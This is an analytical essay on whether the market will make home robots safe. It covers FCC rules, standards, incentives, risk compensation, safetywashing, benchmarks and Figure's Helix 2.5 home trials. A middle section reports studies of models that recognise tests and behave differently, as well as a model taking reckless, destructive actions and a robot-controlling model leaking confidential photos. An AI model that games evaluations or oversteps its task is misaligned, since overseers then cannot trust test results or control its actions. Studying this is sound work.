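Gruendel's public statements show how little outsiders can learn from what a company's staff write. On 30 June 2025, two months before he lost his job, he praised Figure's "safety-forward approach to product development" in a LinkedIn post about its battery. The battery may well have been safe, but a reader would hardly have guessed that, by his later account, he had been warning managers about the robot for months.

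### A ban based on where robots are made

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises equipment that uses radio, stopped authorising new models of foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices", so companies can't import or sell those models in the United States. This is the strongest action any American authority has taken against home robots, but it has little to do with injuries. The ban covers humanoids, robot dogs and household robots above 4.4 pounds (2 kg), according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). Models already authorised can stay on sale, and people can keep the robots they own.

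The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) gives two reasons for the addition. Dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the supply chain, and attackers could use the robots' network connections to watch Americans or take control of the robots remotely. A hijacked robot could hurt someone. The evidence included a flaw, discovered in 2026, that exposed camera feeds and floor maps from thousands of household robots.

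However, the test depends on where the robot and its parts are made. To count as domestic, a robot must be made in an American factory, and American parts must account for more than 65% of its component costs, rising to 75% in 2029. The test does not measure force, balance or judgement around children. The ban would not cover a domestic robot with the same camera flaw, and even a very secure foreign robot would need an exception from the Department of War.

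The ban will probably affect prices more than safety. China has roughly 85% of the world market for humanoids, and a Morningstar analyst said the restriction protects American developers from price competition (Chan, 2026, *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*). In the earlier example, the ban would help the American robot compete against a Chinese one, whether the American robot was the careful one or the cheap, dangerous one.

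### When rules hold back safer designs

Many roboticists worry that safety rules will slow the development of safer robots. Most existing rules assume a robot is bolted to the floor or rolls on a stable base. In the proposal for ISO 25785-1, ISO acknowledges that its earlier industrial standards don't address the hazards of robots that must balance to stay upright. A rule that required every robot to cut its power in an emergency would make a humanoid fall, and a strict minimum distance between robots and people would stop even a padded humanoid from handing someone a cup.

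Waiting for safety standards can do harm in workplaces. The Robot Report argues that makers can't safely deploy humanoids alongside people until the new standards are complete, which it expects to take two to three years. Meanwhile, a warehouse might keep using an older machine that injures more workers. This concern is weaker for homes, at least in America, because 1X could take 10,000 orders for NEO without waiting for any of these standards.

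The FCC's ban shows that a rule can get in the way of a safety improvement. Under existing rules, a foreign robot already on sale couldn't have received even a security patch once its category was on the list. To prevent this, the FCC issued a waiver the same day, which lasts until at least January 2029. But the waiver covers only software and firmware, so a maker might still be unable to fit a better sensor to an older model.

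Regulators can avoid some of this by specifying the result they want instead of the method. For example, a rule could require a robot to stop without falling on anyone and let the maker choose how. IEEE asks for standards precise enough to apply consistently but flexible enough to allow innovation. However, checking compliance with a flexible rule takes a skilled inspector, while almost anyone can check whether a red button cuts the power.

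Europe's Machinery Regulation could create a similar problem for learned safeguards. A maker that relies on a self-evolving network to recognise a child's hand under a kettle needs an outside assessment. The maker may be able to avoid that expense by leaving the network out of the safety system and fitting a simple distance sensor, which can't tell a hand from a mug.

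## Harms that sales do not correct

Regulators and courts can catch some of the dangers that families miss, but Russell's hope depends mainly on the market. Premise 4 is that commercial pressure addresses all the harms that matter.

The LessWrong essay treats frequent failures as ordinary product defects. Robot foundation models typically complete 80% to 90% of tasks in controlled benchmarks, and a maker has to fix the remaining failures before it has a product to sell. The need to make a sale does not correct the harm a robot causes in somebody's home after passing its tests.

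Suppose a robot makes a dangerous mistake once in 50,000 chores. A maker that tests it on 10,000 chores has an 18% chance of seeing the mistake. Once 100,000 robots are each doing 20 chores a day, the mistake happens about 40 times a day. If the mistake is scalding someone, the maker will soon hear about it and want to fix it. Sales pressure can therefore correct some faults that tests miss, but only after people get hurt. If the mistake is leaving a camera feed open to strangers, the families using the robots may never find out.

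The essay gives several reasons not to leave such problems to companies. Chatbot providers haven't prevented serious harms, and their products have allegedly contributed to psychosis and suicides. Buyers may demand more of a home robot, but its maker can change the software at any time, so the robot may not behave as it did when they tried it out. Liability is unclear. Driverless cars and delivery robots have had accidents, even though avoiding collisions and obeying traffic rules is a much better-defined goal than being safe in a home. Start-ups developing robot foundation models have raised at least $7.9 billion, while research on the models' safety remains scarce.

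The essay comes from people who are founding an institute to promote this research, so they have an interest in showing that companies neglect it. The essay concedes that companies have clear incentives to improve safety when it doesn't cost too much.

### A fault that stays hidden

Garfinkel, who proposed the house-cleaning robot, was more optimistic about hidden failures. When he answered readers' questions about his 2020 interview in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a reader called Elliot agreed with him that an AI system's goals and abilities develop together during training. But Elliot thought a system could seem aligned throughout training and turn out to have slightly wrong goals only once it was extremely powerful, because no training could reproduce being the most powerful agent on earth, with new resources and strategies.

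Garfinkel replied that two things would have to go wrong. Developers would have to use a training method that looks promising but produces murderous systems, and it would have to be impossible to notice the method's serious faults before such a system existed. He doubted both. He thought a method based on learning human preferences would need to be "really terrible" to lead to mass murder, but acknowledged that some arguments about mesa-optimisation, in which training for one goal produces a system that pursues another, might count against his view.

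Garfinkel also expected warning signs. If a method tended to make systems deceptive, people would probably see failed or fairly harmless deceptions first. Someone training a robot only to remove dust would notice the mistake before the robot could turn a doorknob. This depends on gradual progress, with many training runs over several years and time to learn from mistakes. He put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century at 0.1% to 1%, which he considered high enough to justify a lot of work.

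His reply amounts to multiplying two probabilities. If $B$ means that the training method is bad and $M$ means that people miss this until it is too late, then

$$P(\text{hidden disaster}) = P(B) \times P(M \mid B)$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the method has a 10% chance of being bad and that people miss 2% of bad methods. The risk is 0.2%. But some bad methods might produce systems that behave well only while someone is testing them. If one bad method in ten does this, and people miss 60% of those, then

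$$P(M \mid B) = 0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.078$$

The risk rises to 0.78%, and about three-quarters of it comes from methods whose faults don't show up in tests. Garfinkel's optimism therefore depends heavily on whether AI systems behave the same way in tests as in use.

### Models that recognise a test

AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that an international panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio concluded in early 2026 that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

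Testers can't rely on a model to mention that it has recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which asked Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it raised the possibility unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. A tester who read only the unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

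Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six openly available models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. Using each model's internal activity, a simple statistical classifier could tell test questions from real users' messages much better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign that it recognised a test. They also mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were not reliable.

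Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes what a model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave two Claude models a task with an obvious way to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but barely changed Fable 5.1's, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

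OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. The models may have been responding to their guesses about what the testers wanted, which could make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

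These findings support Garfinkel's prediction that people would see warning signs before a catastrophe. But developers have sometimes released models despite seeing them. Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicates it is aware that these actions are transgressive. When Anthropic later released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents. Releasing a model with a low risk may be reasonable, but Garfinkel's argument depends on people acting on warnings as well as noticing them.

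The warnings may also be getting harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The company gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

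A robot could probably recognise a test more easily than a chatbot could, since a laboratory with a crash dummy looks nothing like a family kitchen. The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows that sales can fail to correct a product that behaves well only when tested, though Volkswagen's engineers built in that fault on purpose. The company fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and fully cut pollution only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Owners had little reason to complain, because the cars drove well and the fumes mostly affected other people. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, and American regulators exposed the software in 2015.

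### When the maker profits from the harm

Volkswagen was breaking the law, but a company can also make money legally from something that harms its customers. Another reader raised this objection to Garfinkel's interview. A company that sells cleaning robots gains nothing from torn cushions, so it has good reason to prevent them. But with recommendation systems, automated advertising and stock trading, a company can often earn more by ignoring what users or other investors want.

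1X wants household recordings to improve NEO, which creates a partial conflict of this kind. Customers also benefit if their robot improves, but they bear most of the harm if someone steals the recordings. A home robot can collect far more than a fixed camera because it moves around the house and may store the floor plan and the family's daily schedule. It may also record visiting children, who, unlike the buyer, can't refuse the terms.

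The conflict is sharper for a companion robot designed to hold a child's attention. Suppose the robot costs $50 a month and 5% of families cancel each month. The average family stays for 20 months and pays $1,000. If the maker programs the robot to plead with the child whenever someone tries to switch it off, and cancellations fall to 2.5% a month, the average family pays $2,000. The maker would then have a financial reason to keep a feature that harms the child.

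The pleading works because people's choices don't always match what is good for them. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) notes that people often choose things they regret the next day, and that a product optimised for their choices can become addictive or manipulative. Parents might notice the pleading and return the robot, and a rival could sell one that doesn't plead. Parents would find it harder to notice a dependence that grows slowly over a year, especially if the robot also keeps the child happy while they cook.

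Profit encourages safety much more when the customer bears the cost of harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider that sells access to other firms. Those firms bear costs when the AI is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer model. Competition between the firms generally increases the provider's investment in safety. By the same logic, a robot maker that must compensate scalded guests would pay more for a safer robot foundation model. A maker that loses nothing when a child becomes dependent on its robot does not have this incentive to pay for a model that prevents such dependence.

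In the same model, government audits and fines increase investment in safety without requiring public money, but they reduce profits and may slow adoption. Subsidies increase both safety investment and profits, but taxpayers pay for them.

### Safer robots, riskier chores

Even if makers fix a danger, total harm may not fall, because families may respond by giving the robot riskier work. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that safety regulation leads drivers to take more risks, an effect known as risk compensation. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a review by Hedlund, which found that this happens in some settings but not others. It depends on how visible the safety measure is, how much people think it helps, whether they have a reason to change their behaviour, and how much control they have over it. All four factors seem likely to encourage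 risk compensation with home robots. Makers will advertise their safeguards, and families that want more help can ask the robot to do more.

In an invented example, a million families have robots that they trust only with laundry, although the robots can also cook. Cooking causes 20 serious accidents per million meals, compared with one per million laundry chores. New safeguards then make both tasks ten times safer, and the families let the robots cook.

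| | Chores per home each month | Serious accidents per million chores | Serious accidents each month in a million homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old safeguards, laundry only | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| New safeguards, laundry | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| New safeguards, cooking | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| New safeguards, both | 160 | | 130 |

Each chore is ten times safer, but robots now cause 30% more accidents. If the families let them cook only 30 meals a month, cooking would cause 60 accidents and the total would fall to 70. At 45 meals, the total would be the same as before the chores became safer.

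More robot accidents do not necessarily mean more accidents in the home, however, because people also burn and cut themselves when they cook. If families had three serious accidents per million meals, their cooking caused 180 accidents a month before the robots took over. The monthly total for people and robots then falls from 280 to 130. Whether the families are safer depends on what the robot replaces, which a maker's accident figures wouldn't show.

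Makers can offset safety gains too. Some factories in the earlier experiments used better sensing to run their robots faster at the same accepted level of risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and others in which competing AI companies do something similar. A breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer, but it also lets companies build more powerful and riskier systems to beat their rivals, which can cancel the entire safety gain.

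The safety gain remains if companies are already so close to the limit of performance that going further would cost too much. For example, if a maker already runs its robot's arm as fast as the motors allow, a better sensor makes the robot safer because the maker can't use it to speed up the arm. Small improvements may help most when makers care little about safety, because those makers are already near the limit. A careful maker that has been running its robot slowly has more room to speed it up.

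Overall risk can also increase in Trager's model, as it does in the table, but only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely in practice. Risk compensation usually reduces the benefit of seat belts and bicycle helmets without cancelling it. Better safeguards for home robots would probably also reduce harm, though by less than tests on individual chores suggest.

Weak regulation can have a similar effect. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that develops a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe, because the developer can leave more of the safety work to the specialist. A law that covered robot makers but not the developers of their models might have the same problem.

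### Selling general progress as safety

Companies can also appear to make progress on safety without doing much work on it. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting an improvement in general ability as an advance in safety. To see how easily this could happen, they gave each of 26 chat models an overall ability score, using the combination of ability test results that captured the most variation between the models. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on overall ability. On every test in this table, a higher score means a safer model.

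| Test | What it measures | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, maths scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. A company could therefore train a larger model, report better results on ETHICS and TruthfulQA, and call this safety research.

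If a robot gets better at recognising bleach, it becomes safer, and a family may not care whether its maker calls the work safety research. But a higher overall safety score does not mean that every kind of harm has become less likely. In these results, more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and a companion robot's maker might be happy to leave that fault in place.

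Later studies found that the problem goes beyond general ability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. One widely used bias test agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, and it is often the only bias test companies report when they release a model. A robot maker could choose whichever test makes its product look best without faking any results.

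Some scores reward models for being indiscriminate. *Safety, or Just Capability?* examines R-Judge, a test in which a model labels records of agents' work as safe or unsafe. The unsafe ones make up 52.7% of the total. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time. The headline score, which combines these two figures, is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} = 0.69$$

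Five of the 21 real models scored lower, even though they could partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. A robot that treated every request as dangerous would do well on a test like this but would be useless at home.

Greater capability can also make a system less safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a more capable model may deserve a worse safety score, because GPT-5 could produce harmful information about weapons that GPT-2 couldn't. Likewise, a robot that learns to use a knife becomes more dangerous in one respect even if its judgement stays the same.

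Despite these problems, a maker that works on safety can make a safer robot. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, concludes that ability and safety improve partly independently. Training aimed at safety made agents considerably less vulnerable than greater general ability alone would have. But buyers will have trouble telling that maker's results from those of a rival that chose a flattering benchmark.

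### From home robots to more powerful systems

Russell hoped that the market for home robots would prepare companies for superintelligent machines. It can do so only if enough of what the companies learn about human values carries over to those machines.

Garfinkel's argument suggests that it could. When progress is gradual, developers can learn from small mishaps and improve their methods before the stakes rise. Homes would produce many kinds of mishaps, and a good method for learning what a family wants without written rules might also help an AI system that plans a city. The LessWrong essay adds a more speculative reason. Robotics has little training data and mistakes are expensive, so developers may need to invent systems that learn more efficiently and keep learning on the job. If the most powerful future systems come from that work, research on robot safety would apply to them directly.

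Language models give some grounds for optimism. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), which sets out an alignment researcher's intuitions, says that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable. Developers have also seen little scheming or collusion so far, so they can use some models to monitor others. But the post says that alignment hasn't improved enough for the higher stakes, and that if models began to scheme, even measuring their alignment would be hard.

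Elliot's objection is harder to answer for these systems than for home robots. A family can switch off its robot, and the maker can correct the software after an accident. Neither remedy works on a system powerful enough to resist correction. A critic of Garfinkel's interview also worried that alignment methods that work on weak systems might fail on stronger ones, and that commercial work on these methods could speed up general progress more than safety. The close link between general ability and tests of people's preferences gives this worry some support.

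Safety doesn't carry over reliably even between today's systems. The models in Sun and colleagues' experiment refused far fewer dangerous requests when they controlled a robot than when they answered in text. The LessWrong essay cites another experiment, in which a Claude model steering a robot photographed confidential material for a user, although it wouldn't reveal a user's secrets in text. Safety training for a kitchen robot could similarly fail in a system that runs a power grid.

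How much carries over also depends on the safeguard. Soft joints and short braking distances don't make a system that runs in a data centre any safer. Knowing not to mix bleach with ammonia is useful in more places but covers only one danger. Methods for checking that a robot behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it would probably help most with more powerful systems, but they are among the hardest to sell, because a family can't see the difference between a robot that has passed such a check and one that hasn't.

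## Is it safety or raw capability that holds up home robots?

Premise 5 is that a home robot's other abilities will arrive before its safety. If robots still can't do most chores, safety is necessary for wide sales but isn't what is holding them back, so making robots safer won't bring those sales any closer.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure published one of the most informative tests of household skill in September 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in its Figure 03 robot with a new model, Helix 2.5, to tidy toys, fold towels and make beds. The company had collected no training data in these homes. 박정환 (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, lists how often the robot completed the whole chore:

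| Chore | What counted as success | Without human-behaviour data | Helix 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet in place, duvet spread out | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

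Both models had the same design and learned the chores from the same data, but Helix 2.5 was first trained on Index, Figure's dataset of human activity. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that more than 90,000 people contribute to Index each week. Figure's text gives 9% for the weaker model, but the counts in its chart come to 8%.

A trial counted as a failure if the robot left part of the chore unfinished, such as a toy on the floor, or if a person had to step in for safety. The 56% therefore measures more than raw capability, and the counts don't separate the two kinds of failure.

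The 40% for toys is better than it sounds. Suppose the robot has the same independent chance $r$ of putting away each of 14 toys. Then

$$r^{14} = 0.40 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx 0.94$$

To finish 99% of rounds, however, it would need $r \approx 0.9993$. Its failure rate per toy would have to fall nearly ninetyfold, from about 6% to 0.07%.

Figure trained a separate version of the model for each chore, using data from other places, so the test covers new homes and new objects but not new chores. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, Helix 2.5 needed half as much data per chore as the company's previous model, and Figure says it hasn't solved general-purpose humanoids. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry say the model can't really generalise. That seems too harsh for a robot that made two-thirds of the beds in homes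 it had never entered, but it would need another round of training to take on a new chore such as sorting socks.

### Dishes, laundry and a cooking pot

Most other chores are further behind. Rivière and Denain (2026) rated six household tasks in *Where Autonomy Works*, a February assessment for the research institute Epoch AI. They considered only laundry folding and bedroom tidying to be validated in the laboratory. Robots had serious limitations in cleaning a kitchen, watering plants and taking out the trash, and cooking was at an early research stage.

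They name transfer to new objects, places and tasks as the main bottleneck. A factory can keep a robot's surroundings the same, but people don't want to retrain a home robot whenever they buy new pans. Robots had loaded dishwashers, for example, but nobody had tested them on a nearly full one or on plates with dried food. Helix 2.5 appeared seven months later and improved transfer to new homes, though mainly for the kinds of chores that they had already rated highest.

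Their assessment is good evidence that skill is a serious obstacle, but weaker evidence that it is a bigger one than safety, because they judged each task on reliability, speed, cost and transfer and did not rate the risk of injury separately. For household tasks, they mention danger mainly for cooking.

General-purpose language models have a similarly uneven record. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave such models control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

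The models did much better at walking than at housework, which the average doesn't show. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Thirty of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes came from playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts onto a cart, tasks that few families need help with.

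Dedicated robot software can do better with dishes. Figure's earlier model, Helix 02, unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes. However, The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company didn't give an error rate or say how many attempts the video took.

In simulated tests in October 2026, four leading language models beat dedicated robot models at following instructions and understanding space. All four fell behind a dedicated model at manipulation tasks such as opening doors and pouring, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. Once someone told it to hold the handles, the robot lifted the pot steadily with both hands. If the pot had been full of hot soup, not knowing to use the handles would have made the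 robot dangerous as well as clumsy.

Some of these scores may also reflect how engineers connect the model to the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller that moves the body.

### Brooks on hands and prices

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded Roomba maker iRobot, expects the problem with hands to last. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that the large sums companies are spending on training won't make today's humanoids dexterous. His main reason is that people handle objects largely by feel, while companies train humanoids mostly on video and recorded movements, which contain little information about touch. Edwards (2025), in *Pioneering roboticist Rodney Brooks says humanoid robots matching human skills*, summarizes Brooks as claiming that current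 approaches won't reach human-level dexterity on a useful timescale.

Brooks published the essay in September 2025, and progress has been fast since then. Figure 03 has fingertip sensors that detect forces as small as three grams, and Helix 2.5 folds towels after learning from human activity. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee had GPT-6 Astra paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm in September 2026. But small errors matter little with towels and paintbrushes, and the empty washing machines fit Brooks's view better. His prediction seems less likely to hold than it did a year ago, but nobody has refuted it.

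Cost is another obstacle. Rivière and Denain think a robot that reliably folded laundry and cleaned could open up a large market even at around $20,000. An American household pays an average of $175 for a cleaner's visit, so a robot at that price that replaced weekly visits would pay for itself in about two years. At the $130,000 they list for Figure 03, it would take about 14 years.

Prices will probably fall, but not as much as computer prices did. Brooks thinks machines that move real loads might at best fall to a quarter of their current price, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). That would bring Figure 03 down to about $32,500. Agility Robotics says a home humanoid must cost no more than a family car, and many new cars cost more than $32,500. NEO already sells for $20,000, although we don't know whether 1X can build it for less than that. Price could therefore delay some robots, but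 it probably isn't what holds up all of them.

Running costs could be a bigger problem for robots that depend on the largest language models. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a firm that sells robot evaluations, puts the cost of model use at about $115 for each of the hardest tasks that the best model completes on real robots. That is two-thirds of the cost of a cleaner's visit.

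### Three metres from a walking robot

Brooks also makes a strong case that safety is the obstacle, at least for legged robots. He advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot, and many kitchens are too small for that. He writes that humanoids won't be certified to work around people until someone designs a much safer one (Ars Technica's *Why iRobot’s founder won’t go within 10 feet of today’s walking robots*). Several years ago he was "way too close" to one of Agility's Digit robots when it fell, and he hasn't dared to approach a Digit while it is walking since, according to Briefly's *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots*.

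Brooks observed that company videos never showed people near a moving humanoid unless furniture stood between them. That has begun to change. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a Figure video in which a person hands the robot a basket for the things it picks up. But a company can choose which videos to publish, so we can't tell from this one how often the robot falls.

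The size of the robot matters a great deal. If two robots have the same shape and materials, mass $m$ grows with the cube of height $L$, and the height $h$ from which the centre of mass falls grows with $L$. The energy of a fall is therefore

$$E = mgh \propto L^3 \times L = L^4$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A robot half as tall would hit the floor with a sixteenth of the energy. Figure 03 weighs 61 kg and stands 173 cm tall, so it would fall with roughly 520 joules, about twice as much as the lighter NEO. Makers can also put the robot on wheels, so the danger of falling could hold up walking humanoids without holding up every home robot.

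Ordinary mistakes can be dangerous in every design. In Rachman and colleagues' example, a 99% reliable robot makes 100 mistakes a day. If one in 1,000 of those mistakes seriously hurt someone, the robot would cause a serious injury every ten days on average. But they use the example to make a point about reliability, and fewer mistakes would make the robot more useful as well as safer.

Agility also names both capability and safety as barriers to the home, along with cost. It calls safety "arguably the most important", but says that humanoids' capability also falls short of what a home requires. For Agility, safety means an externally validated statistical estimate of the risk of injury, and a robot that works 95% of the time isn't good enough. Rivière and Denain think that just over 90% reliability at laundry and cleaning could be enough for a large market. Both could be right, because a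 robot can fail at a chore without hurting anyone.

### Harm from failures and harm from successes

Suppose a robot attempts $N$ tasks a year in one home and fails at a share $p$ of them. A failure does serious harm with probability $q$, and a success does so with probability $s$. The expected number of serious harms a year is then

$$H = N\left[(1-p)\,s + p\,q\right]$$

A robot can do harm by failing at a task, such as when it drops a kettle, or while succeeding at one, such as when it cleans a floor with bleach and ammonia. Raw capability mostly affects $p$. Soft joints and a safe way to abandon a task lower $q$. Semantic safety and alignment lower $s$, because they keep the robot from competently doing something harmful.

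The table uses 50 tasks a day, with $q = 0.001$ and $s = 0.00001$. These values are illustrative, and real ones would differ greatly between folding towels and frying food.

| Failure rate $p$ | Yearly harm from failures | Yearly harm from successes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.83 | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Cutting the failure rate from 10% to 1% removes more than four-fifths of the harm, while halving $s$ removes only 4%. At a 10% failure rate, an engineer who improves the robot's grip therefore does more for the family's safety than one who teaches it about chemicals.

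The priorities reverse as the robot fails less often. When it fails at only one task in 1,000, successful tasks cause about nine-tenths of the harm, and halving $s$ cuts the total by 45%. Even a robot that never failed would seriously harm someone about once every five and a half years in each home. No family would accept that rate, and better grasping couldn't reduce it.

Skill can also make harm more likely. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, models controlling a robot refused few of the dangerous requests. If a robot tries to pour bleach into ammonia, a skilled one is more likely to fill the room with toxic gas, because a clumsy one may miss the bucket. This effect appears in the formula's column for successes, where harm rises slightly as the robot improves.

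The formula treats $q$ and $s$ as fixed, but better perception would probably lower both. A robot that recognises a child's hand can avoid scalding it even if the robot fails to make the tea. Families may also give a more skilled robot more work. If failures are equally harmful, a robot that fails 10% of the time on five tasks a day does about as much harm as one that fails 1% of the time on fifty.

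The formula also shows how 90% reliability could satisfy buyers and still be compatible with Agility's standard. At 50 tasks a day, a robot that is 90% reliable fails about 1,825 times a year. If a family would accept one serious harm in 1,000 years, then no more than about one failure in 1.8 million could cause serious harm, even if all the robot's successes were harmless. That might be achievable for a robot that carries towels, but it would be very hard for one that carries boiling water.

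### Which one would arrive last?

If today's best home robots were perfectly safe but no more capable, Helix 2.5 would still fail to finish 60% of its rounds of tidying toys, and robots still couldn't cook a meal. Some enthusiasts would buy one, and nervous families might be more willing to try one, but most households would get too little help for their money.

If home robots could do every chore but had only their present judgement, they would be worth far more to a family. They would also carry out dangerous requests competently. Safety would then be the main obstacle to sales, provided that buyers, insurers or regulators recognised the danger.

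As of late 2026, premise 5 looks false for a robot that does varied chores, because raw capability is the more immediate obstacle. That may change, since skill seems to be improving faster than judgement. Playground compares each leading robot model with $\pi_0$, the best model in its index in October 2024. The leader's odds of outscoring $\pi_0$ rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and then more than ninefold in the next three months. In Zhang and colleagues' planning tests, skill rose far more than judgement as open-source models got larger. The comparison is rough because those models were older and worked only from text.

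Companies can also demonstrate skill much faster than safety. Figure measured Helix 2.5's success rate in 420 trials. To show with 95% confidence that a robot does serious harm less than once in 1,000 years of home use, a maker would need about 3,000 years of use without any serious harm. At 50 tasks a day, that is roughly 55 million tasks. A fleet of 3,000 robots could do them in a year, but the robots would already have to be in homes.

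This delay affects sales only where someone requires the evidence. A maker that has to satisfy a cautious insurer may wait years after its robot has learned the chores. A maker that sells directly to American families can start selling without the evidence and will collect it as customers use the robot.

### Selling a robot before it is ready

Remote operation can get a robot into homes before its software is good enough. The operator supplies skill and much of the judgement about danger, such as recognising a bottle of bleach. NEO's maker already plans to rely on operators. Agility dismisses the practice and calls a robot that only appears autonomous a "deceptively disguised trick", because it can't scale in a helpful way.

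The cost of labour supports Agility's point. If a robot works 60 hours a month and an operator earning $20 an hour steers it throughout, the operator costs $1,200, more than twice NEO's monthly rent. If the robot needs the operator for only a tenth of that time, the cost falls to $120. Remote operation can help a company start selling, but the robot must soon do most of the work by itself. An operator also can't prevent a fall caused by a broken joint or a lost connection.

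A company can instead sell a robot for a narrow task. Rivière and Denain report that DYNA Robotics' machines folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that the clients accepted 99% of them. They add that robot vacuums and lawn mowers already form a market of about $10 billion, though the machines do very little.

The choice of task can matter more than how well a robot does it. Suppose a laundry robot handles ten items a day and fails on 10% of them, but only one failure in a million and one success in ten million cause serious harm. It would seriously harm someone about once in 1,400 years. The general-purpose robot in the last row of the table is a hundred times more reliable but does nearly 300 times as much harm. A machine that only folds laundry isn't a full home robot, but its maker could add chores one at a time as the evidence improves.

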